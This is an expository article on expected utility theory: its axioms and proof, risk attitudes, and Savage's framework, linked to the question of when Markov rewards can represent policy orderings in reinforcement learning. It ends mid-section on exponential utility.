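# The limits of expected utility: risk sensitivity, Allais choices, and preferences over policies that no expected reward can represent

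## Lotteries, policies and what it means to represent a preference

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses among options whose results are uncertain. The agent assigns a number, a utility, to each possible result, weights each utility by its probability, and prefers the option with the largest total, called its expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern foundation in 1944, when they proved that an agent whose preferences meet a short list of axioms chooses as though it were maximising expected utility. Economists and philosophers have argued about the axioms ever since, partly because many people violate them when offered carefully chosen gambles.

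A closely related question arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Much of the field assumes what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes come down to maximising the expected sum of a number received step by step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this hypothesis by studying which tasks a reward can express. Both debates are about when numbers of a particular kind can represent a preference, and the same few terms can be used for both.

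### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An *outcome* is a complete description of what the agent ends up with: a sum of money, a state of health, a whole course of events. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare an option that reliably yields 5 units of reward with one that yields 11 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but an agent might well prefer the sure 5. (A sure thing counts as a lottery with all its probability on one outcome.)

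A *mixture* of two lotteries runs lottery A with probability *p* and lottery C otherwise. For instance, tossing a fair coin to decide between the sure 5 and the gamble produces a lottery with a 0.5 chance of 5, a 0.25 chance of 11 and a 0.25 chance of nothing. The notation keeps only these final probabilities. If an agent cares whether chance enters in one stage or two, the outcomes must include that difference.

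A *preference ordering* ranks all the lotteries under consideration from worst to best, possibly with ties. It is complete, meaning that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is also transitive, meaning that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.

When outcomes are amounts of something the agent wants more of, one lottery *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every level, and a higher chance of exceeding some level. Winning 11 with probability 0.6 dominates winning 11 with probability 0.5. Neither the sure 5 nor the gamble dominates the other, because the sure 5 is more likely to exceed 4 and the gamble is more likely to exceed 6. Every utility function that rises with the amount gives a dominating lottery the higher expected utility,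 so agents with very different attitudes to risk can agree whenever one lottery dominates another, even if they disagree about other comparisons.

### A policy as a choice of lottery

Reinforcement learning models sequences of decisions with a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A *Markov reward* is a number for each step that likewise depends only on the current state and action.

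A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each situation, what the agent does or with what probabilities. It is stationary if those probabilities depend only on the current state, and deterministic if it always gives a single action. A *trajectory* is one complete course of states and actions. If the rewards along a trajectory are *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and the discount factor is γ (at least 0 and below 1), then its *return* is

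G = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Suppose a courier starts at a depot with a parcel and has two steps in which to earn something from it. The road costs 3 and always leads to the town. The ferry costs 1 and reaches the town with probability 0.8; otherwise it ends up at a distant harbour. In the town the courier delivers the parcel for 10. At the harbour the courier can sell it for 5 or go home with nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. Consider the policy of taking the ferry and, at the harbour, tossing a coin between selling and going home:

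| Trajectory | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|
| ferry, town, deliver | 0.8 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |
| ferry, harbour, sell | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 |
| ferry, harbour, go home | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | −1 |

This is a lottery whose outcomes are trajectories. Taking the road gives a different lottery, which puts all its probability on one trajectory with a return of −3 + 9 = 6. Longer problems work the same way, because the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the actions and transitions along it. So in a fixed environment, choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery over trajectories.

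Policies and lotteries do not correspond one to one. An environment offers only some lotteries, so the courier, for example, has no policy that gives a sure 8. Several policies can also produce the same lottery. A courier who takes the road never sees the harbour, so policies that differ only in what to do at the harbour lead to the same outcomes. Abel and colleagues give an example of someone who wants one of two policies and rejects the other, although they differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can reproduce that preference, because both policies have the same expected reward whatever the rewards are. This is a rather weak counterexample to the reward hypothesis, since the preference is not about anything that could happen under either policy.

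### Four ways to represent a ranking by numbers

A function *represents* an ordering if it gives one option a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it. For a *policy ordering*, a complete ranking of all available policies, the strength of this claim depends on how the numbers are calculated. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares seventeen ways of specifying an objective by the policy orderings that each can produce. The table shows four of them, ranging from very permissive to very strict, where π is a policy, τ a trajectory and E the average over the lottery that the policy produces.

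| Number given to a policy | Formula | An example for the courier | Road | Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number at all | J(π) | 1 if delivery in town is at least 75% likely, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility of the trajectory | E[u(τ)] | 1 for delivery in town, less 0.5 for seasickness on any ferry trip | 1 | 0.3 |
| Expected value of a function of the return | E[f(G(τ))] | 1 if the return is at least 5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
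| Expected return | E[G(τ)] | the return itself | 6 | 6.65 |

Requiring only that higher-ranked policies get higher numbers, and tied policies the same number, places almost no constraint on a ranking. With finitely many policies, we can number them from the bottom of the ranking up. But an agent that can randomise has infinitely many policies, and Subramani and colleagues construct an ordering of these that no such numbering can represent. It ranks policies by the probability of taking a certain action at the first step, and breaks ties by the probability of another action at the second step. Each first-step probability would need its own interval of numbers to make room for the tie-breaks, and no two intervals could overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many probabilities between 0 and 1 but only countably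 many rational numbers. Apart from lexicographic orderings like this one, the interesting questions concern the three stricter forms.

The *expected utility of the trajectory* applies expected utility theory with whole histories as the outcomes. The utility can depend on anything in the history, including the order of events, what the agent did ten steps ago, and whether it ever took the ferry. If only finitely many trajectories are possible, an ordering of the lotteries over them can be represented by such an expected utility exactly when it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

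A *function of the return* depends only on a trajectory's total reward. Economists often treat money this way, using a concave function, one that flattens out as the total grows, to model aversion to risk. This restricts which preferences can be represented when the reward is given in advance, as it is with money, but not when someone may choose the reward, the discount factor and the function together. Subramani and colleagues prove that E[u(τ)] and E[f(G(τ))] can then produce the same policy orderings. Their construction resembles decimal notation. If there are ten possible transitions (a state, an action and the next state), give them the rewards 0 to 9 and set the discount factor just below one tenth. Each trajectory then has a unique return, so *f* can assign it any utility. The proof needs numbers of unlimited precision and places no conditions on *f*, which may fall as the return rises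 or jump suddenly. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the equivalence means in practice.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the *expected return*. We can adjust only the rewards for single steps and the discount factor, because there is no *u* or *f*. With the courier's current rewards, the ferry has the higher expected return, but the road has the higher chance of a return of at least 5.

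### Making one policy best and ranking them all

Someone designing a reward might care only that the right policy is optimal, not how the other policies rank. Skalse and Abate show that any stationary deterministic policy can be made optimal with a reward of 0 for the action it prescribes in each state and −1 for every other action, because the policy then earns 0 and no policy can earn more. If a task only specifies that one such policy should be optimal, every task has a Markov reward, and they call the problem "rather trivial". But no Markov reward makes the randomised policy of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

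But the construction does not control how the other policies are ranked. Abel and colleagues discuss a four-by-three textbook grid with a wall, a goal and a fire. They object that naming the fastest route to the goal as the task does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that stays at the start for ever. A reward of 0 for each prescribed move and −1 for any other can even rank the agent that walks into the fire higher. Suppose every move succeeds and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that stays at the start by bumping into the edge of the grid makes a wrong move at every step, and loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent that follows the prescribed route most of the way and then veers into the fire makes one or two wrong moves before the episode ends, and loses less than 2.

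This matters because training often stops at a policy that is not optimal. Skalse and Abate give the example of robotics, where finding the best policy is typically not feasible, so the reward must also correctly rank the inferior policies that training might produce. Subramani and colleagues give the same reason and add that the ordering is the finest-grained test they know of, since it registers any difference that would show up in a set of acceptable policies.

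The practical argument requires the right order only among policies that training might reach, which is weaker than a complete ranking because there are many policies that no sensible training method would ever produce. But a reward cannot always meet even weaker requirements. Abel and colleagues consider dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and partially ordering them so that some pairs are left uncompared. In both cases, they find tasks that no Markov reward can express.

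### Two different failures

When no reward produces a given policy ordering, two different things may have gone wrong, and they are easy to confuse.

The ordering may not be an expected utility of any kind. In an example from Subramani and colleagues, an agent makes one choice between actions A and B, each of which leads to its own trajectory. The ordering depends only on whether the probability of A is at least one half: all policies that meet the threshold are tied, and all the others are tied below them. Suppose a utility *u* of the trajectory represented this. Taking A for certain is better than taking B for certain, so u(A) > u(B). Tossing a fair coin between them is exactly as good as taking A for certain, so

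u(A) = ½u(A) + ½u(B),

which gives u(A) = u(B), a contradiction. The trouble is the averaging. The expected utility of a mixture is the same mixture of the expected utilities, so it changes steadily as the probability of A falls from 1 to 0, and it cannot stay level down to one half and then drop. Making *u* depend on more details of the two trajectories does not help.

Expected utility can represent some other orderings that no sum of Markov rewards can. Abel and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must use each of two actions in exactly one of two states, and Subramani and colleagues turn it into an ordering. States X and Y alternate forever, the agent starts in either with equal probability, and in each state it can take action *a* or action *b*. The two deterministic policies that use different actions in X and Y tie for best, and the two that use the same action in both states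 tie for worst. A utility function over trajectories represents this ordering by assigning 1 if the actions alternate throughout and 0 otherwise.

No Markov reward can represent this preference. Among policies that take *a* in X, the better one takes *b* in Y, so *b* must get more reward than *a* in Y. Among policies that take *b* in X, the better one takes *a* in Y, which requires the opposite. The conflict arises because the reward for a step cannot depend on the previous step, not because of the averaging. A reward that gave 1 whenever the action differed from the previous one would rank all four policies correctly.

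## The axioms behind expected utility and what each one does

No average of utilities can represent the policy ordering with a threshold at one half. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the exact conditions under which such an average can represent an ordering of lotteries. The conditions are four axioms about preferences, not about utilities or averages.

### The four axioms

A ≽ B means that the agent ranks lottery A at least as high as lottery B, A ≻ B means that it prefers A, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent. The mixture *p*A + (1 − *p*)C gives lottery A with probability *p* and lottery C with probability 1 − *p*.

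| Axiom | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferences do not run in circles |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ~ B for some *p* from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one in between |
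| Independence | For all A, B and C and any *p* between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≽ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred |

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate the axioms with an apple, a banana and some chocolate. Completeness allows an agent to like the apple and the banana equally, but the agent must have some view of how they compare. Someone weighing justice against mercy might have no such view. Suppose the agent likes the apple best and the chocolate least. Continuity then requires that, for some biased coin, the agent is indifferent between a sure banana and a toss that gives the apple on heads and the chocolate on tails. The independence example has two coins with the same bias. Both give chocolate on tails, but one gives the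 apple on heads and the other gives the banana. An agent who prefers the apple to the banana must prefer the apple coin, however unlikely heads may be.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states that an ordering of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* on outcomes such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of *u* under A is at least as high as under B. It also states that *u* is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that the functions on outcomes whose expected values represent the same ordering are exactly those of the form *au* + *c*, where *a* and *c* are numbers and *a* is positive.

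The proof builds *u* from the agent's preferences. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. Completeness and transitivity let us pick a best outcome *b* and a worst outcome *w*. If the agent is indifferent between *b* and *w*, it is indifferent between all lotteries and a constant *u* represents its preferences, so suppose it prefers *b*. Let [*p*] be the lottery that gives *b* with probability *p* and *w* otherwise.

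1. A higher chance of the best outcome is always better. Compare [0.7] with [0.5]. We can arrange them so that both give *b* half of the time and both give *w* three tenths of the time. In the remaining fifth, [0.7] gives *b* and [0.5] gives *w*. By independence the shared part makes no difference, so the agent prefers [0.7]. The same argument works for any two probabilities.
2. Each outcome *x* has a matching chance. By continuity, there is a number *u*(*x*) for which the agent is indifferent between *x* and [*u*(*x*)], and by step 1 there is only one. In particular, *u*(*b*) = 1 and *u*(*w*) = 0.
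3. In any lottery, we can replace each outcome *x* by its match [*u*(*x*)]. Each replacement changes one branch and leaves the rest alone, so by independence the agent is indifferent to it. After the last replacement only *b* and *w* are left, and the total chance of *b* is the sum of each outcome's probability times its *u*, which is the expected utility.
4. So every lottery is exactly as good as some [*p*], where *p* is its expected utility. By step 1, the agent ranks lotteries by this number.

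Suppose the courier from the earlier example now cares only about what happens to the parcel. Delivery is the best outcome, with a utility of 1, and going home with nothing is the worst, with a utility of 0. If the courier finds selling the parcel exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of delivery and a 0.4 chance of nothing, selling has a utility of 0.6. A lottery with a 0.8 chance of delivery, a 0.1 chance of a sale and a 0.1 chance of nothing then has an expected utility of 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.86. A lottery with a 0.7 chance of delivery and a 0.3 chance of a sale has an expected utility of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, so the courier must prefer it despite the lower chance of delivery.

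The converse, that ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms, is easier to prove. The ranking is complete and transitive because expected utilities are real numbers. Mixing A and B each with C, with the same positive weight *p* on A and B, multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by *p*. The sign of the difference doesn't change, so independence holds. Continuity holds because the expected utility of *p*A + (1 − *p*)C passes through every value between those of C and A as *p* goes from 0 to 1.

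For uniqueness, suppose the expected value of another function *v* represents the same ordering. Since the agent is indifferent between *x* and [*u*(*x*)], their expected *v* must be equal:

*v*(*x*) = *u*(*x*)*v*(*b*) + (1 − *u*(*x*))*v*(*w*) = *v*(*w*) + (*v*(*b*) − *v*(*w*))*u*(*x*).

Rescaling *u* means multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant, as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. This can change the zero and the unit, which are arbitrary, but it preserves ratios of differences. The step in utility from nothing to a sale is therefore always 1.5 times the step from a sale to delivery.

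HET Website's *The Early Debates* reports that Paul Samuelson and William Baumol at first condemned the theory because it seemed to bring back measurable utility, which economists had abandoned in favour of rankings alone. But the scale comes from preferences over lotteries, so it need not measure how much pleasure the courier gets from a sale. Also, only the utilities of outcomes have a fixed scale. Squaring every expected utility in the courier's example would keep the lotteries in the same order, but the squares would no longer be averages of any values assigned to the outcomes.

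### The axiom missing from the 1944 book

The proof relies mostly on independence, yet von Neumann and Morgenstern did not list it as an axiom. Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, explain that it was implicit in the notation of the 1944 book. There, mixing applies to "utilities", each of which corresponds to a class of lotteries between which the agent is indifferent. Mixing two classes only makes sense if it does not matter which lottery we pick from each, and this is the substitution in step 3. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with mass. We can add masses because swapping an object for another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. This is an established fact about physical objects, but Fishburn and Wakker point out that no comparable evidence supports substituting lotteries.

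Norman Dalkey identified the hidden assumption in a little-noticed 1949 paper, and Edmond Malinvaud published the explanation in 1952. Marschak (1950) had already published the axiom in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, which added a fourth postulate on rational choice to three others and derived expected utility from them. John Nash stated the same condition in the same issue of *Econometrica*, and letters collected by Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) make it plausible that he found it independently.

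Samuelson was harder to persuade, and Moscati (2016), in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory*, describes him as initially a severe critic. In 1950 the statistician Leonard Savage won him over by letter, at first with an argument about betting. Samuelson soon found a different argument more convincing, based on the words "mutually exclusive", which von Neumann and Morgenstern had already used to describe the branches of a lottery.

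The argument for independence is that nobody gets two branches of a lottery together, so one branch can't affect the value of the other in the way that having a right shoe makes a left one worth more. Independence can fail for things we do have together. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, remark that few people's tastes in blends of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy it. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, illustrates the argument with a coin toss. On tails you get C whatever you chose, and on heads you get A or B, depending on which you picked before the toss. Your choice makes no difference if the coin lands tails, and if it lands heads you have a plain choice between A and B, so you should pick the one you preferred all along.

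This argument does deal with a common misunderstanding. In HET Website's example, one travel agency offers a ticket to Paris and another a ticket to London, and each has a 20% chance of giving you vouchers for London theatres instead of the ticket. The vouchers would be a good reason to switch to London if they came with the ticket, but they are no reason to switch because you only get them if you don't get the ticket.

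The argument is weaker if what might have happened changes how a result feels. If the vouchers are replaced with a film about Paris, someone who has just missed a trip to Paris may sit through it cursing their luck, but enjoy it more after missing a trip to London. The film is then not quite the same outcome in the two lotteries. Defenders of the axiom can describe the outcomes in more detail, with drawbacks that depend on how far they take this. The coin argument also assumes that the agent should make the same choice before the toss as after heads, which some critics of expected utility deny.

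### Three outcomes in a triangle

With three outcomes, expected utility theory can be drawn in a two-dimensional diagram. Jacob Marschak introduced the diagram, and Mark Machina later used it to compare expected utility with its rivals. The horizontal axis shows the probability of the worst outcome, *p*₁, and the vertical axis shows the probability of the best, *p*₃. The probability of the middle outcome, *p*₂, is 1 − *p*₁ − *p*₃. Every lottery is a point in a right-angled triangle. The right angle is a sure middle outcome, the far end of the horizontal side is a sure worst outcome, and the top is a sure best one. Moving up shifts probability from the middle outcome to the best, and moving left shifts it from the worst to the middle. Both are improvements by stochastic dominance, so better lotteries lie up and to the left. The mixtures of two lotteries form the straight segment between them.

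An indifference line joins lotteries that the agent ranks equally. For an expected-utility maximiser with utilities *u*₁ < *u*₂ < *u*₃, these are the points where

*p*₁*u*₁ + (1 − *p*₁ − *p*₃)*u*₂ + *p*₃*u*₃

has the same value. The equation describes a straight line with slope (*u*₂ − *u*₁)/(*u*₃ − *u*₂). Since the slope does not depend on the probabilities, all the lines are parallel. The courier's slope is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. To accept an extra 0.1 chance of going home with nothing instead of making a sale, the courier requires an extra 0.15 chance of delivery instead of a sale, and this rate of exchange is the same everywhere in the triangle.

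Independence also implies that indifference lines are straight and parallel, without any mention of utility. Suppose A ~ B. By independence, any mixture of A and B is as good as B mixed with itself, which is B. So every point on the segment between A and B is as good as its ends, and the indifference line through them is straight. If we move A and B halfway towards any third lottery C, the segment between the new points is parallel to the original and half as long. By independence, the agent is indifferent between its ends too. Other choices of C and other proportions give indifference lines with the same slope across the rest of the triangle.

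Most orderings over lotteries are not expected utilities, mainly because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. Shifting one percentage point from one outcome to another always changes a lottery's expected utility by the same amount, whatever the other chances are. A general ordering need not behave this way. If we fix the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, an expected-utility ordering over *n* outcomes leaves only *n* − 2 numbers to choose. With three outcomes only one number is left, so the agent's preferences in one small patch of the triangle of lotteries settle its preferences everywhere. If an ordering's indifference curves have slope 1.5 almost everywhere but 1.4 in one corner, expected utility cannot represent it, even though the agent trades off the three outcomes in much the same way throughout.

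Linearity restricts an ordering less when fewer lotteries are available. If the only options are three certain outcomes, the corners of the probability triangle, utilities can rank them in any order. An agent that can randomise must also rank mixtures of those outcomes, and linearity leaves it far less freedom in how to rank them.

### Several utilities in place of a complete ranking

Completeness has had few enthusiastic defenders. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" as an idealisation, and Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a parallel theory without it. McCarthy and colleagues quote his view that completeness, unlike the other axioms, is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". A rational person may be unable to compare two careers or two medical treatments.

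Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 that expected utility can still represent preferences that violate completeness, but may need several utility functions to do so. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) restates and extends this result. If there are finitely many outcomes and the preferences are transitive, continuous and satisfy independence, then there is a set of utility functions such that A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as high an expected utility as B under every function in the set. The set is unique except for changes that leave the preferences the same, such as adding an average of two functions already in it. Leonetti proves a similar result for countably many outcomes when each lottery has only finitely many possible results. But for any uncountable set of outcomes, some preferences meet all the conditions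 and have no such set of utility functions.

Suppose the courier can only narrow the utility of selling the parcel to between 0.5 and 0.7. A sure sale is then incomparable with a 0.6 chance of delivery, because the gamble is better if the utility is 0.5 and the sale is better if it is 0.7. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent courier would prefer the gamble if the chance of delivery rose to 0.62, while this courier still could not compare the two. In the triangle, two lines run through each lottery, with slopes 1 and 7/3. Points above both lines are better than the lottery, points below both are worse, and the courier cannot compare the lottery with points in the two wedges between the lines.

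Preferences that violate transitivity can sometimes still be represented by expected utilities, but this takes more than one utility function. One example is a committee of three expected-utility maximisers that decides by majority. Mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion never changes any member's vote, so the committee satisfies independence. But if one member ranks the options apple, banana, chocolate, another ranks them banana, chocolate, apple, and the last ranks them chocolate, apple, banana, then majorities prefer the apple to the banana, the banana to the chocolate, and the chocolate to the apple. Leonetti proves that every relation that satisfies independence and ranks each lottery at least as high as itself can be represented by a collection of sets of utility functions, where A ≽ B exactly when each set contains at least one function that gives A at least as high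 an expected utility as B. For the committee, the sets are the three possible pairs of members' utility functions.

### Priorities in place of continuity

Continuity excludes outcomes that are infinitely worse than others. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies an agent for whom any chance of a particular disaster, however small, makes a lottery worse than every lottery without that chance. Suppose a courier feels this way about drowning and prefers delivery to a sale. Continuity requires some mixture of delivery and drowning to be exactly as good as a sure sale. But any mixture with a chance of drowning is worse than the sale, and certain delivery is better, so no such mixture exists.

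Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent who satisfies the other three axioms still maximises expected utility, except that each utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares the averages of the first number, and looks at the next only to break a tie. For the courier, drowning could have the utility (−1, 0), a sale (0, 0) and delivery (0, 1). The average for a lottery is then (−*p*₁, *p*₃). Two different points in the triangle never tie, so the triangle contains no indifference lines. No single number can represent the ordering, for the same reason as with the lexicographic policy ordering described earlier. A finite list is enough when there are finitely many outcomes, but Nakamura notes that Hausner's general axioms can yield an infinite one. The lists are also less tightly determined than ordinary utilities. For instance, adding any multiple of the first number to the second leaves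 the ordering unchanged, because the second only matters when the first is tied.

Shakerinava and colleagues had safety requirements in mind. In their four-step planning example, the agent in one state gives up a high reward on the right because going left is safer. In another state, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward. Such ties are natural in a diagram, and they also arise when the first priority is to reach a goal that several routes are certain to reach and the second is to get there quickly. But two real journeys hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of drowning. A courier who always puts safety before pay would turn down any amount of money to avoid an extra risk of one in a billion, and would almost never get to compare the pay.

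Average utility can still represent preferences when both completeness and continuity are dropped. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) show in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* that transitive preferences that satisfy independence always have a representation that combines the two generalisations. Each utility is a list, and there may be several such lists, which must all agree for one option to rank above another.

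### Curved and fanning lines without independence

If we keep completeness, transitivity and continuity but drop independence, we can still give each lottery a number, but that number need not be an average of the utilities of its outcomes. The indifference lines may curve, or they may be straight but not parallel.

Take an agent who scores lotteries in the triangle by

V = (*p*₃ + ½)/(*p*₁ + ½).

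A higher chance of the best outcome raises the score and a higher chance of the worst lowers it, so the agent respects stochastic dominance. The indifference lines are straight, but they fan out from a point outside the triangle and are steeper for better lotteries. A sure middle outcome scores 1, as does lottery B, which has a 0.2 chance of the worst outcome, a 0.2 chance of the best and a 0.6 chance of the middle one. If a fair coin is tossed and tails replaces either option with the worst outcome, the sure outcome becomes a lottery that scores 0.5/1 = 0.5, and B becomes one that scores 0.6/1.1, about 0.55. If tails brings the best outcome instead, the scores are 1/0.5 = 2 and 1.1/0.6, about 1.83. The agent is indifferent between the original options, but prefers the lottery made from B when tails brings the worst outcome and the one made from the sure outcome when tails brings the best.

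Machina calls this pattern fanning out and uses it to explain the choices that Maurice Allais made famous. The pattern violates independence, but it is systematic, since the same formula governs every choice. It also keeps part of the axiom. Mixing two equally good lotteries still gives one that is equally good, so the lines remain straight. The ranking of two lotteries can change only when each is mixed with a third. Several theories that replace expected utility keep a weaker form of independence like this one.

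### Savage's version, with probabilities drawn from preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. But the probability that a candidate will win an election is not given, and reasonable people may disagree about it. In 1954 Savage built a theory in which the agent's preferences determine both the utilities and the probabilities.

In Savage's framework, a *state* settles everything the agent is uncertain about, such as which horse wins a race. A *consequence* is what the agent ends up with. An *act* assigns a consequence to every state, and the agent's preferences are over acts. Savage replaced independence with the *sure-thing principle*, under which a preference between two acts does not depend on the states in which they have the same consequence. Fishburn and Wakker give an example with bets on three horses, with payoffs in dollars.

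| Winner | Bet *f* | Bet *g* | Bet *f*′ | Bet *g*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Horse 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Horse 3 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |

If horse 1 wins, *f* and *g* pay the same, and so do *f*′ and *g*′. If either of the other horses wins, *f*′ pays the same as *f*, and *g*′ the same as *g*. So an agent who prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer *f*′ to *g*′. This rests on the idea that persuaded Samuelson, which is that only one horse will win.

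The principle alone does not give expected utility. Fishburn and Wakker explain that with three or more events, and the usual assumptions of ordering and continuity, it is equivalent to an additive form, in which the value of an act is

V₁(*f*₁) + V₂(*f*₂) + … + Vₙ(*f*ₙ),

where *f*ⱼ is the consequence if event *j* occurs. Each event has its own function, and these need not be related. Someone who values an umbrella only when it rains fits this form perfectly well. Expected utility is the special case in which each Vⱼ is the probability of event *j* times one common utility function. Without a common function, preferences cannot separate probability from utility, because we could double the probability of rain relative to sunshine, halve the value of everything that happens in the rain, and predict the same choices.

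Savage therefore needed more axioms. One requires the agent to rank consequences the same way in every state that matters. Another requires its bets to reveal a stable view of which events are more likely. If the agent would rather win a prize when horse 1 wins than when horse 2 wins, it treats horse 1 as more likely to win, and changing the prize must not reverse this. If there are enough states to divide events as finely as necessary, these comparisons determine a single probability for each event.

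When the probabilities are known, the sure-thing principle becomes as strong as independence. Fishburn and Wakker assume that the agent cares only about the lottery an act produces, and that events can be divided into parts of any probability. If there are *n* equally likely events, swapping the consequences of any two leaves the lottery unchanged, so the agent must be indifferent to the swap. This is possible only if the functions V₁ to Vₙ are identical apart from added constants. They then amount to a single utility function, with each event weighted by 1/*n*, and continuity extends the result to events with unequal probabilities.

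## Which attitudes to risk expected utility can hold

An agent can turn down a gamble with a higher average payoff than the sure alternative without violating expected utility theory, because the theory averages utilities, not money, and places no restriction on the utility of money. In the earlier choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing, two agents can choose differently while both satisfying all four axioms. An agent whose utility is the amount itself compares 5 with ½ × 11 = 5.5 and gambles. An agent whose utility is the square root of the amount compares √5 ≈ 2.24 with ½√11 ≈ 1.66 and takes the 5.

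The square root is concave, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Going from 5 up to 11 adds 1.08, while going from 5 down to nothing subtracts 2.24. Under any concave utility, the average utility of a gamble is at most the utility of its average, so the agent never prefers a gamble to receiving its average for sure. A convex utility has the opposite effect. An agent whose utility is the square of the amount gets 25 from the sure 5 and an average of 60.5 from the gamble, and would still gamble if the sure amount were 7. A utility function can also be concave over some amounts and convex over others, which allows the same person to insure a house and buy lottery tickets.

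Utility may be concave because extra money brings diminishing benefit, but also because a person dislikes risk itself. Skalse and Abate observe that most people would prefer a sure $900,000 to an even chance of $2,000,000, and one reason they give is that the larger sum is less than twice as good. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue that the benefit of extra money is only one input into risk attitude under expected utility, and that the attitude to "pure risk" is a separate one.

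### Certainty equivalents and the Arrow–Pratt measures

The *certainty equivalent* of a lottery is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the lottery. For the square-root agent, the gamble on 11 has a utility of ½√11, so its certainty equivalent is (½√11)² = 2.75. The gamble's average payoff is 5.5, so the agent would give up as much as 2.75 on average to avoid the risk. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines the difference between the average payoff and the certainty equivalent as the *risk premium*.

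In the 1960s Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt developed a measure of how risk-averse a utility function is at a given amount *x*, its *absolute risk aversion*:

A(*x*) = −u″(*x*)/u′(*x*)

Here u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. We can't use u″ alone, because doubling every utility doubles u″ without changing any preference. Dividing by u′ removes the effect of the scale.

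The measure gives the approximate premium for a small risk, as the textbook section *13.4 Risk Aversion* derives. Let the lottery have mean μ, variance σ² and certainty equivalent C. Near μ, the utility of C is about u(μ) + u′(μ)(C − μ), and the lottery's expected utility is about u(μ) + ½u″(μ)σ². These must be equal, so

μ − C ≈ ½A(μ)σ².

The square root has A(*x*) = 1/(2*x*). If someone with this utility owns 100 and faces an even chance of gaining or losing 10, the formula gives a premium of ½ × 0.005 × 100 = 0.25, and the exact premium is 0.2506. The formula is much less accurate for the gamble between 11 and nothing, where it gives 1.375 and the exact premium is 2.75, because the square root bends so much between those amounts.

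If we cut the stakes from 10 to 1, the premium falls to about 0.0025, a hundredth of what it was, while a favourable bet's average profit falls only to a tenth. So an agent with a smooth, increasing utility function accepts any favourable bet if the stakes are small enough, however risk-averse it is over large ones.

*Relative risk aversion* is *x*A(*x*), and suits risks that are a proportion of what the agent owns. The isoelastic utility functions, (*x*^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), have constant relative risk aversion α and become the logarithm at α = 1. The square root belongs to this family, with α = ½. If an agent has isoelastic utility and its wealth and all the stakes double, the premium doubles too.

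### Exponential utility

Absolute risk aversion is the same at every amount if utility is exponential. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, call exponential functions the most widely used non-linear utilities. The risk-averse version is u(*x*) = −exp(λ*x*) with λ below zero, and the risk-seeking version is exp(λ*x*) with λ above zero. In either case, the certainty equivalent C must satisfy exp(λC) = E[exp(λX)], which gives

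C = (1/λ) log E[exp(λX)].

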